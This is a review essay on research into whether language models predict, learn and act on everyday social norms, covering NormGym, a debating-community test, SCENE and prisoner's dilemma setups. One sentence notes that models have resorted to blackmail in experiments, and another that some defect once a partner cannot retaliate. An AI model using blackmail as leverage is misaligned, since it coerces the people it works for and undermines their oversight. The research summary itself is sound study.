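| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5, but its estimates followed the differences between scenarios slightly better, accounting for 91 per cent of the variation in the averages, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-4.5. Dev's invented ratings show how this can happen. Each is exactly two points too low, so the differences between scenarios are still correct.

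Many of the models' largest mistakes involved familiar places. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, perhaps because participants were thinking of hymns and scripture and the model's prediction didn't reflect this. All four models also underrated mumbling at the cinema, by 2 to 3 points. Mumbling is generally frowned on, but it is the considerate way to talk during a film. All four overrated kissing at the cinema, which Strimling and colleagues think may reflect how often it happens in fiction. These explanations are speculative, but they suggest that models have trouble when a short phrase leaves out something people take for granted.

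The results show that written language contains enough information to predict these norms, which counts against the view that people can learn them only through direct experience. They do not refute Collins, whose argument from socialisation is consistent with good performance on topics that people have written a lot about and agree on.

### Opinions and predictions

People and models answered different questions in this study. The participants said how appropriate they found each action, while the models predicted the participants' average rating. Dev may know that he is stricter than other people. If someone had asked him to predict the averages, he might have answered 4, 3 and 7 and made no error. The test counts his strictness as ignorance, so it could make people look less knowledgeable than they are.

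Strimling and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that when people rate how appropriate something is, they mostly report what they take to be a shared standard, not a personal preference. This is partly true, since someone who hates dancing can still agree that it is fine at a party. But people can also disagree with a norm that they know others hold. *Whose Norms?*, a project at the University of Michigan, separates personal preferences from shared standards by asking participants in five countries both what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

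The same four researchers answered the objection more directly in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026). They asked 320 people to estimate the average ratings of the 555 scenarios, as the models had done, and compared the answers with those of six models. The models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating an action as simply right or wrong when the question asked for an average. The different instructions therefore cannot explain away the models' advantage, though beating the average person is a weaker result than beating nearly everyone.

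The follow-up also found that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. People's errors are idiosyncratic, so they largely cancel out when researchers average many people's estimates. Models repeat their own errors from one run to the next and share many of them with other models, so averaging several models helps little. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that every estimator has a typical error of σ and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always match. The typical error of the average of n estimates is then

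σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 25 people make unrelated errors, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to a fifth. In the 2025 study, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.5. At the mean correlation, averaging 25 models would leave 72 per cent of the typical error, and adding more models could not bring it below 71 per cent.

People and models together did substantially better than either alone because they make different mistakes. Someone unsure how a remark will be received at work would therefore learn more from a model and a few colleagues than from several models. Errors that models share also matter when many people rely on the same few systems, since all of them could get the same mistaken idea of what is polite.

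### Predicting how people react

Someone who knows that an action is wrong still has to judge whether anyone will object. *Beyond Right and Wrong*, by Rai, Kuang and colleagues including Bicchieri (2026), tested whether models can make this judgement. Its dataset, NormReact, uses 450 everyday norm violations described on Reddit. In the United States, 871 people each read three scenarios and said how the person responsible and the observers would feel, what the observers would do, and what they should do. The observers were family and close friends, acquaintances and coworkers, or strangers.

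People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship. Doing nothing made up 22 per cent of the reactions they expected from family and close friends, 38 per cent from acquaintances and 60 per cent from strangers. Direct confrontation made up 35 per cent for family and close friends, 12.5 per cent for acquaintances and 8 per cent for strangers. People expected more anger, contempt and disgust from strangers than from friends, so they did not expect strangers to be more forgiving. They expected strangers to keep quiet because a stranger who tells someone off may be breaking a norm too.

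Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models expected harsher sanctions than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. Four predicted more inaction from strangers, but the models as a group were still least accurate about strangers. On a score that penalises both missed sanctions and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.8 for family and close friends, 0.7 for acquaintances and 0.48 for strangers. When the researchers asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

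The models also predicted shame and guilt, which are milder reactions, less often than people did. These made up about 19 per cent of the emotions that people expected in the offender's family and close friends, but only 4 to 11 per cent of those that models predicted. A sister who is ashamed of what her brother did may apologise for him or help to put things right, which a model will miss if it predicts only anger from her.

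Rai and colleagues suggest that writing may contain more moral outrage than everyday life does. People complain online about the neighbour who shouted at them, but seldom describe neighbours who noticed an offence and said nothing. A model that learns what a group forbids from these complaints could therefore overestimate how strongly people react to offenders. Post-training may also contribute by rewarding decisive answers, but the study included no base models, so it cannot separate the two possible causes.

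The human answers are also expectations, not records of what observers did. People tend to overestimate how often others will enforce a norm, so the models may be exaggerating an estimate that is already too high. Rai and colleagues worry that people who ask chatbots how others will react could come to believe their communities are more punitive than they are. In Bicchieri's account, such a mistaken belief can keep a norm going.

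### Standards that people cannot fully state

The tests so far concern judgements that people can express as a number or a choice from a list, so they reveal little about whether a model has learned standards that people apply but struggle to describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, looked for such standards in creative and professional work. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes for stories and jokes, decisions on academic papers and the acceptance of software changes. They used these to make 42 prediction tasks, such as working out which papers would win prizes.

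For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the judgements. They began with features that a computer program can check, such as whether a software change makes a failing test pass. They then added criteria that someone can write down and a language model can apply, such as whether the message with the change explains why it was made. Finally, they trained a language model directly on the texts and the judgements. If the trained model predicts better than the programs and written criteria combined, it must have learned something that they leave out.

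The researchers measured success by how often a method ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over. Guessing would score 0.5. For votes on short stories, the programs and written criteria reached 0.665 and the model trained on the judgements reached 0.792. The share of predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

(0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57,

or 57 per cent, leaving 43 per cent that nobody had managed to state.

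Written criteria missed some of the predictable preference in every field. The gap was widest in creative writing and academic peer review, where it was typically a third or more, but it reached 26 per cent in some mathematics tasks and 28 per cent in some software tasks. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers expected, and written criteria captured about 85 per cent of the predictable preference in votes for them. When two people examined texts that the criteria had underrated, they often noticed clear writing, novelty or a twist at the end, but they found it hard to say what produced these qualities.

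The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. In academic publishing, for example, criteria captured 64 per cent of what was predictable about prizes, which small panels award, but 58 per cent of what was predictable about citations, which depend on a whole field. Spangher and colleagues note that this pattern fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. If they are right, the result also counts against a pessimistic reading of Collins, because a network learned from examples what nobody could write down as a rule.

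The researchers do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They tried to rule out other explanations by searching for criteria until new ones added little, improving the wording, using stronger models as judges and removing giveaways such as the time of posting. But language models proposed or refined the criteria, and an experienced editor might have stated some of what the models missed. In most tasks, the network also learned from thousands of labelled verdicts, far more than a newcomer to an office or a village would see. The study does not cover manners, but if they work in a similar way, developers who give an agent a list of polite behaviours will leave out part of what people respond to.

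### Answers in the training data

A model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions and answers, a common problem known as contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of contamination in 13.8 per cent of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, including two thirds of those on philosophy. When the researchers rewrote 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, the scores of six models fell by 7 percentage points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Psychological questionnaires have the same weakness. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires and found that models could recall the questions, explain the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score.

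Models are especially likely to have already seen the material in a test of norms when it comes from Reddit, where people describe their conduct and others vote on who was in the wrong. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), researchers had a model retell dilemmas from one such forum in neutral language, then asked it three times whether each came from that forum. They kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never recognised. NormReact's situations come from a collection published in 2020, so models may have seen them, but the researchers collected new reactions.

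Strimling and colleagues did not report checking for contamination. Memorised averages are unlikely to explain their result, because a model that had memorised them would not have been 3.7 points out on reading in church. They also combined every behaviour with every setting, which produced scenarios that few people can have written about, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview. A model could still have learned from similar surveys, since the design dates from a 1974 study.

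Rewording a scenario can show whether a model responds to its meaning or to its resemblance to a familiar one. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to the wording of 30 published moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People strongly condemned someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" (average rating −2.94) but were close to neutral when the purpose was "to shave him" (0.48). GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions −3.90 and −3.82. It also condemned closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

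The model did adjust to some changes. For instance, it judged copying a classmate's notes less severely than copying their exam answers. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The method is still useful because it detects the kind of overshadowing that Collins and Thorne described, in which a model misses an important change because the wording is familiar. Researchers can go further by inventing the norm itself, so that the model has no published answer to recall.

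### Norms outside the United States

Both the 555 scenarios and NormReact measure American norms, which people have written about extensively in English. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, extended the first test to 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings of 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours with 10 settings and had been rated by more than 25,000 people.

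The models made societies look too similar. On average, their estimates varied between societies 43 to 49 per cent as much as the survey responses did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given action. The correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey averages, calculated separately for each scenario, averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. None of the models, in either English or Arabic, reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Using local languages in a sample of 16 societies improved the estimates a little.

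Models captured differences between societies much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. More generally, they did best on behaviours that people who disapprove would call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about these differences. Travel writers will warn visitors about kissing in public, but may not mention how much to talk on a bus. This would fit the expectation that text is a poor source for things nobody thinks to mention, although 15 behaviours are too few to establish it.

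When the researchers named no country, the models' ratings were closest to those they gave for the United States and other English-speaking countries. An assistant that does not know where its user lives may therefore apply its own idea of American manners. One weakness of the survey is that about 70 per cent of participants in a typical society were students. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, so the high share of students is unlikely to explain the models' large errors.

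### Stating a norm and acting on it

Even a model that predicted every rating perfectly might ignore the norms when carrying out a task. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, praises the study by Strimling and colleagues but warns against equating knowledge of norms with an inclination to follow them. People often break norms they know, and models that have resorted to blackmail in experiments very probably had the relevant knowledge too. Broersen similarly argues that chatbots do not base their conduct on what they know.

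*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference with 550 simulated scenes seen from an agent's viewpoint. The agent receives an ordinary goal, such as reaching a place across the road, and a list of possible actions. It can reach the goal with or without following a norm that the instructions do not mention. For example, it can use the pedestrian crossing or walk straight through the traffic. Other scenes involve a queue, a borrowed object or a tap that someone should turn off. The researchers scored the planned actions separately for reaching the goal and for following the norm.

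Taken together, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. They did better when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and better still when the instructions stated the rule. So the models could often behave acceptably but did not do so reliably without a reminder, and there is usually nobody to remind them of an unwritten norm.

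A further experiment with Gemini 3 Pro helps to explain the failures. The researchers gave the model either general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000 or a description of the relevant objects and their positions, without stating any norm. The description helped more, which suggests that the model had less trouble knowing the norm than noticing that the scene called for it. Part of the difficulty may be in interpreting images, so a text-only agent might do better.

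Similar failures occur in tasks that don't involve norms. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text, and found that the agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. The gap between knowing a norm and following it may therefore be partly a general weakness of language-model agents.

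## Testing whether a model can learn the norms of an unfamiliar group

Every office has unwritten rules, such as who may interrupt a meeting and which mug belongs to whom. A language model may have read a great deal about offices, but not the unwritten rules of one it has just joined. Like any newcomer, it has to learn them by watching what people do and how they react to each other. Three experiments from 2026 tested models in this situation. In the experiment that was hardest to pass by guessing, the best model finished its task without breaking the group's hidden norm in just over half of the trials. Models learned mostly from their own mistakes and little from watching others, and weaker models often copied habits that the group did not require.

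### Why the norms have to be arbitrary

Suppose an agent enters a simulated café and joins the queue. Researchers cannot tell whether it noticed that customers here queue or is relying on what it learned about cafés from its training text. They can avoid this problem by using a norm that no training text would lead the agent to expect, such as one where customers move only on even-numbered turns and punish anyone who moves on an odd one. If the agent follows this rule, it must have learned it in the café.

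The rule is an arbitrary norm, meaning that the group enforces it although its content has no practical use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, called such norms "silly rules" and argued that they make a group more stable. Members need to know whether the important rules, such as those against stealing, are still in force, but they may rarely see anyone break one. A dress code gives them more to go on. Suppose, for illustration, that on any day a member has a 2 per cent chance of seeing how the group responds to a breach of a particular rule. With one important rule, the average wait is 50 days. If the group adds ten arbitrary rules, the daily chance of seeing at least one response becomes

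1 − 0.98¹¹ = 0.20,

and the average wait falls to five days. In computer simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, groups whose silly rules cost little to follow held on to their members better after a shock to confidence in enforcement. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, which became better at both following and enforcing norms when the group had a silly rule.

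Newcomers therefore cannot work out what a group enforces by asking which rules would be useful. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who co-wrote the 2018 paper, uses the term normative competence for the ability to learn from behaviour and sanctions what a group permits, and to act on it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account as detecting a sanction, identifying the behaviour that provoked it, and adjusting one's own conduct, including what one sanctions in others. For example, someone who tells a joke in the staff kitchen and hears the conversation stop has to recognise the silence as a reaction, decide whether the joke, their muddy boots or their arrival caused it, and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

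Hadfield argues that developers cannot replace this ability by training models on a fixed set of norms, because norms differ between groups and keep changing. She also co-authored both experiments below that use arbitrary norms, so they share some assumptions about what a norm is.

### A newcomer in a café

NormGym, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, is a simulated world laid out as a grid. Learning takes place in a café with six to ten figures, whose orange, green or blue shirts show their social group. The model controls one figure, the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the rest. On each turn, the model receives an image and a text description, then moves one square or waits. Its task has two parts, such as taking a seat and then leaving.

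One of 50 hidden norms applies to everyone in the café. The norms belong to four families.

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on an odd-numbered turn |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs one step to the left, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

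A figure can break the norm, but it then displays a red cross for one turn, which everyone can see. A newcomer that does this also loses 20 points. It earns 10 points for each part of the errand and loses 0.1 points for each turn, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. A test episode lasts at most 100 turns, so a forbidden short cut could save no more than 10 points. Unlike a player in a social dilemma, the newcomer never has to choose between the norm and its own interest, and only has to find out what the norm is.

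The learning phase lasts 200 turns. All the other figures follow the norm except one, which always takes the shortest route so that the newcomer can observe some violations. After every turn, the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then freeze the final guess and give it to the model in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They arrange the doors, seats and figures so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, which prevents the model from complying by luck.

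An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both parts of its errand without any violations. Both conditions are needed because an agent can finish the errand by ignoring the norm, or avoid violations by standing still. Li and colleagues trained simple neural networks by trial and error, with a million turns of practice on each norm, and the networks came close to the second strategy. They waited on more than half of their turns and achieved joint success in only 8 to 13 per cent of café episodes.

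| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new setting | Errand completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best performance on each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café. Models in NormGym mostly failed to discover the norm. Finding their way around and obeying a norm they knew were smaller obstacles, because the three leading models completed most of their errands and telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed more than four fifths of its failures. In NormAct, the planning test with pedestrian crossings and queues, models often overlooked norms they probably knew.

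Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well in the new setting as in the café, which suggests that they had learned a rule rather than just a safe route. But no model did well on every family of norms. Opus 5 succeeded in 67 per cent of café episodes with queueing norms, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On allocation norms, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48 per cent and Opus 5 in 30 per cent. Many allocation norms differ between groups, so a newcomer in a blue shirt who follows someone in an orange shirt out will use the wrong door.

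The human score of 88 per cent looks like a large lead over the models, but it does not describe an average person. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. Li and colleagues wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks, and they reported only the best performance on each norm. Suppose that everyone had a 41 per cent chance of success on every norm. The chance that at least one person in four would succeed is then

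1 − (1 − 0.41)⁴ = 0.88.

Given the published score, the average participant could therefore have done slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol or far better. The tasks were hard for people too, since even the best performances reached only 67 per cent on allocation norms.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

During one learning phase, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another social group. It held this belief from turn 40 to turn 96, while the other figures made 173 moves that the supposed norm would forbid, about three per turn, without receiving a red cross for any of them. The model dropped the belief only when it received a red cross for one of its own moves.

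One unpunished move would have been enough to refute the belief, because every violation in NormGym brings a red cross. Real groups are less consistent, so an observer might reasonably keep a belief after a few exceptions. But even if a group punished only one violation in 20, the chance that 173 in a row would go unpunished is

0.95¹⁷³ ≈ 0.00014,

or about 1 in 7,000.

The same weakness appeared across the experiment. Li and colleagues had a language model grade each written guess from 1 to 7 for accuracy, and people who checked a sample of the grades agreed with about 70 per cent of them. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw someone else receive a red cross, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The stronger models' guesses improved mostly in the first 50 turns, then levelled off even though the newcomers kept breaking norms and receiving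 red crosses. Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

This fits poorly with the pattern-completion theory of Leibo and colleagues, in which a scolding can teach bystanders as well as the offender. However, the agent's design may explain some of the difference. In the prompts that Li and colleagues published, the model gets a line of text when it receives a red cross, and a separate list keeps up to five of its older penalties. Red crosses on other figures appear only in the image for that turn. The record of the last ten turns includes the other figures' positions but not their penalties, so the model can use those penalties later only if it mentioned them in its own notes. An agent with an equally full record of everyone's penalties might learn more from watching. A fuller record would help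 less with the belief about distance, because new evidence against it appeared on nearly every turn.

Models also invented norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules, and the grading model classed 43 per cent of its rules as spurious, meaning that the true norm neither stated nor implied them. In one episode, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. These additions hardly lower joint success, because an agent can follow them and still finish its errand without breaking the real norm, but colleagues in an office would be more likely to notice an agent obeying rules that don't exist.

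Li and colleagues also tried to train normative competence into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 norms for training and kept 17 for testing. Some exercises rewarded the model for choosing an efficient, permitted move, and others for judging correctly whether another figure's move broke the norm. The model improved at the exercises themselves, even with norms it had not trained on. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53 to 80 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

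Little of this carried over to the full test. Before training, the model never achieved joint success on the 17 norms. The most successful version, which had practised both choosing and judging moves, achieved it in 7 of 51 café episodes (13.7 per cent). It still made almost no use of other figures' behaviour when revising its guesses. Practice on isolated moves did not teach this model to learn a norm over a long interaction, though larger models might gain more from the same exercises.

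In some ways, learning a norm is easier in NormGym than in real life. The instructions state that the group follows a norm and that the model's goal is to infer it, and they explain what a red cross means. The sanction is immediate and identifies the offender. Outside the simulation, people may show disapproval by going quiet, and a newcomer first has to realise that the silence means something.

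### Silence as a sanction

Wynn, Satija and colleagues built a test around that kind of silence in *Reading the Room* (October 2026). Language models in a small debating community discuss difficult exam questions. Two members, both running GPT-5 nano, know the community's norm and always follow it. The newcomer runs Gemma 3 4B, a small model that answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. If the newcomer's latest message satisfies the norm, the other two share their answers and reasons. Otherwise, each replies only "No response."

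The 48 norms govern the form of a message, not its subject. One requires a check mark somewhere in the text, another requires the message to end with the invented word "klomble", and a third replaces "and" with "drendal". Others limit the length or require the word "true" exactly twice. A few, such as opening with a greeting, are ordinary habits, but a model cannot learn from its training text that this group insists on them.

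The newcomer works through 50 questions, each with three rounds of discussion. It mostly observes the other two at first, and later it mostly takes part. Its instructions encourage it to debate and to find ways to restart the discussion if the others will not engage, but they do not mention a norm.

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten discussions, which included the messages that the members accepted and the refusals that the newcomer received. The newcomer still rarely followed the norm, and it answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem.

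The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. The module can use a different model from the newcomer's. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit adjusts the draft to match transcripts of the other members' conversations, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit describes the norm in a sentence or two and then applies the description to the draft.
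- Contrastive compares messages that the members accepted with those they refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what the newcomer and each of the other members appear to believe about the norm.

The modules helped considerably, though unevenly. Direct Edit did best overall and followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the underlying model, following the norm 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Putting the norm into words added a step at which a weaker model could go wrong. But a poor description does not always mean that a learner has missed the norm, just as Polanyi's cyclist can ride without being able to explain how.

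Three of the four module designs also come with instructions saying that the other members share a hidden norm or criterion, and two of these suggest looking for features such as symbols and formatting. Normative competence includes recognising that "No response." is a sanction, and these instructions largely reveal that to the newcomer. The fourth design, Direct Edit, needs no such hint, but only because it imitates the members without inferring what they enforce.

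Success also depended on the content of the norm in ways that have little to do with social learning. Norms that required inserting a symbol, emoji or phrase had a success rate of 61 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for those that required an exact count. A model may fail to use "true" exactly twice because it has not discovered the norm, or because it has but miscounts. Small differences in wording mattered too. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of starting with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time when the word was "zorbax", so testing only one of these words would have been misleading.

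### Copying what nobody requires

People in a group share its norms but also have their own habits. A newcomer to an office who sees a colleague bring biscuits every Friday has to find out whether everyone is expected to. Wynn and colleagues recreated this problem by giving individual members habits that the community did not enforce, such as adding a star symbol or using the invented word "velmish". They then measured over-imitation, which means copying behaviour that is neither useful nor required by the group.

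Modules that followed the norm more often also copied more of these habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified that the norm required a lightning symbol, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish" as required. In another, the norm required a star, but the Contrastive module wrote a rule requiring "velmish" instead. The two designs that focused most on sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, over-imitated somewhat less than the others, but they still over-imitated.

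The newcomer could have separated the norm from the habits by experiment. Suppose it knows that one of four features is compulsory: the lightning symbol, the star, "side" or "velmish". It could send a message with only the two symbols. If the others answer, one of the symbols must be the norm, and a second message with only the lightning symbol would show which. Two well-chosen messages are enough to find one required feature among four. A newcomer that includes all four features in every message always gets an answer, so it can't learn which one is required.

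Developmental psychologists have studied over-imitation in children for years. In the usual experiment, an adult shows a child how to get a reward and includes a step that plainly contributes nothing, such as tapping the box before opening it. Most children copy the useless step along with the useful one. According to Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), when a puppet then takes a turn and leaves out the useless step, children often tell it that it has made a mistake. The children seem to have understood the step as part of how everyone ought to do the task.

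Confusion about what the step achieves is a less likely explanation for the copying. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 per cent of children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and copying increased with age. Children who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than those who did not. They apparently copied it despite knowing it was silly, which is a reasonable response to an arbitrary norm. A newcomer with little evidence may do better to copy too much than to be excluded, so some copying by models could also be reasonable.

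The important question is whether the learner stops copying when there is good reason to. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant a material loss. To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. A newcomer that copied the sonnet could easily run out of words before answering the question or following the norm.

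Accuracy and norm-following both fell sharply with nearly every design and model. Even Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model in the modules, lost more than half its performance on each measure. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately despite the disadvantage. The drop was largest where over-imitation had been most common, but this evidence is indirect. Sonnets and numbered lists also fill the transcripts with distracting text, which could make the norm harder to find even for a model that did not copy them.

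Zhao (2023) showed children how to build a tower. When building was the explicit goal, the children copied the demonstrated actions even though this left them significantly worse off materially. When they saw stacking only as a convention to follow before collecting marshmallows, they found their own ways to collect more. How closely they copied depended on what they thought the activity was for. A direct comparison would need to give children and models the same task and the same explanation of its purpose, and nobody has yet run one.

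For Hadfield, normative competence includes knowing what to sanction in others, as the children's criticism of the puppet illustrates. The NormGym and debating community experiments scored whether the newcomer obeyed the norm, but not whether it would enforce the norm when someone else broke it.

### Why the two experiments disagree about copying

Li and colleagues also tested whether models were merely imitating, and the result looks more favourable. They chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every episode, then gave all the other figures an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. In one of these, it interpreted the pauses as a custom of queueing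 and giving way, and missed the ban.

The models differed greatly in strength. GPT-5.6 Sol is a leading model, whereas the debating community's newcomer was a small model assisted by modules that mostly ran small or medium-sized models. Their evidence also differed. A red cross appears immediately after a single move, so there is little doubt about what caused it, but "No response." follows a whole message, and any of the message's words, symbols or omissions could have caused it. The debating members who know the norm also never break it, so the newcomer never sees anyone else sanctioned.

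The choice of norms also favoured NormGym. Li and colleagues tested only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, so they could find out whether a new habit would disrupt the model's success, but not how often habits mislead a model that is still struggling. Wynn and colleagues drew from their full range of norms, including many that their models seldom followed.

The two teams also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues recorded every habit that the newcomer copied. In NormGym, a newcomer that copied the pauses would take longer but could still achieve joint success, so the score would not reveal the copying. The written guesses are a better comparison, and there the experiments agree more closely, since many of the rules Opus 5 guessed were spurious. Stronger models appear less likely to follow an irrelevant habit instead of the norm, but they still have trouble working out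 what the norm covers.

### Learning the tone of a group chat

Arbitrary norms about doors and invented words make learning easy to identify, but they leave out much of what makes real groups difficult. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) uses norms that a group of friends or colleagues might have. In one scenario, students discuss their exam results in a group chat where members respond to bad news with dark jokes, so someone who offers earnest sympathy has misjudged the group.

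Jacniacki and Bilski arranged norms in opposing pairs so that models couldn't succeed just by using their usual manners. One group might expect members to acknowledge useful information with just an emoji, while another finds an emoji dismissive and expects a written reply. A model that always writes a polite sentence will fit in with the second group but annoy the first.

In each episode, Gemini 3 Flash plays three or four other participants, who know the norm, follow it and respond when the tested model breaks it. The tested model is given the conversation and short descriptions of the participants, but isn't told that a norm exists. It can send a message, react to one or stay silent, and the conversation lasts at most eight turns. Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 episodes with each of six models, then used Gemini 3 Flash to identify violations, sanctions and attempts to make amends.

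The models complied with norms of informal address 99 per cent of the time but with norms of formal address only 64 per cent of the time, and all six had this bias. They also did better in groups that wanted substantial replies (97 per cent) than in groups that preferred a quick reaction (83 per cent). This fits the warning from Leibo and colleagues that habits stored in a model's weights may override a norm in its context.

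After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 made amends 84 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80 per cent. The other four models ranged from 58 to 72 per cent. Models responded to 80 per cent of direct complaints but only 61 per cent of mocking imitations, which suggests that they sometimes missed criticism made as a joke. Making amends is a generous measure of learning because an apology counts, so a model that apologises habitually could score well without understanding what it had done wrong.

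Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also looked for signs that models learn from example. For each episode in which a model broke the norm, they counted how many times it had seen others follow the norm before its first violation, and calculated what share of its later actions were violations. If models learn by watching, more examples should go with fewer later violations, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other four models.

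These correlations are modest, and seeing more examples may not fully explain them. A model will tend to break an easy norm later than a hard one, after seeing more examples, and will probably also break it less often afterwards. That would produce a negative correlation even if the model had learned nothing from the examples. A better test would show the same model either two or ten examples of the same norm, with the number chosen at random, before giving it a chance to break the norm.

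## Measuring whether a model returns cooperation and answers defection

Reciprocity is easier to measure in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in a group chat, where it can be hard to tell whether a message broke a norm or whether a reply was a punishment. In the game, each player has only two possible moves, and both players see every choice. Many recent language models usually cooperate with a partner who has just cooperated and seldom with one who has just defected. But models differ widely in how often they cooperate, and some defect as soon as the partner can no longer retaliate.

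### Setting up the game

In each round, a program gives the model the rules, a record of earlier rounds and a request for its next move. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) used this format, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) adopted it for a much larger comparison.

Affonso's prompts label the options J and F, or with one of five other pairs of letters, and never mention cooperating or defecting, because a word such as "cooperate" might sound like the right answer. The options also appear in random order, since models can be more likely to choose whichever comes first. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that reversing the order of the same two actions lowered one small model's cooperation rate by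 58 percentage points.

Researchers also have to decide how many past rounds to show the model. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, showed their model only the last ten. If both players defected in all ten, the model can't distinguish a tit-for-tat partner from one who always defects. Affonso avoided this problem by showing every earlier round, although *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall makes agents less cooperative.

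Affonso also told the models how many rounds they would play, usually ten. This shows what they do when no later round remains, but it also gives them the textbook argument for defecting from the start. Das and Dube instead told their model only that the game would probably continue, which is a better way to test whether the prospect of future rounds sustains cooperation.

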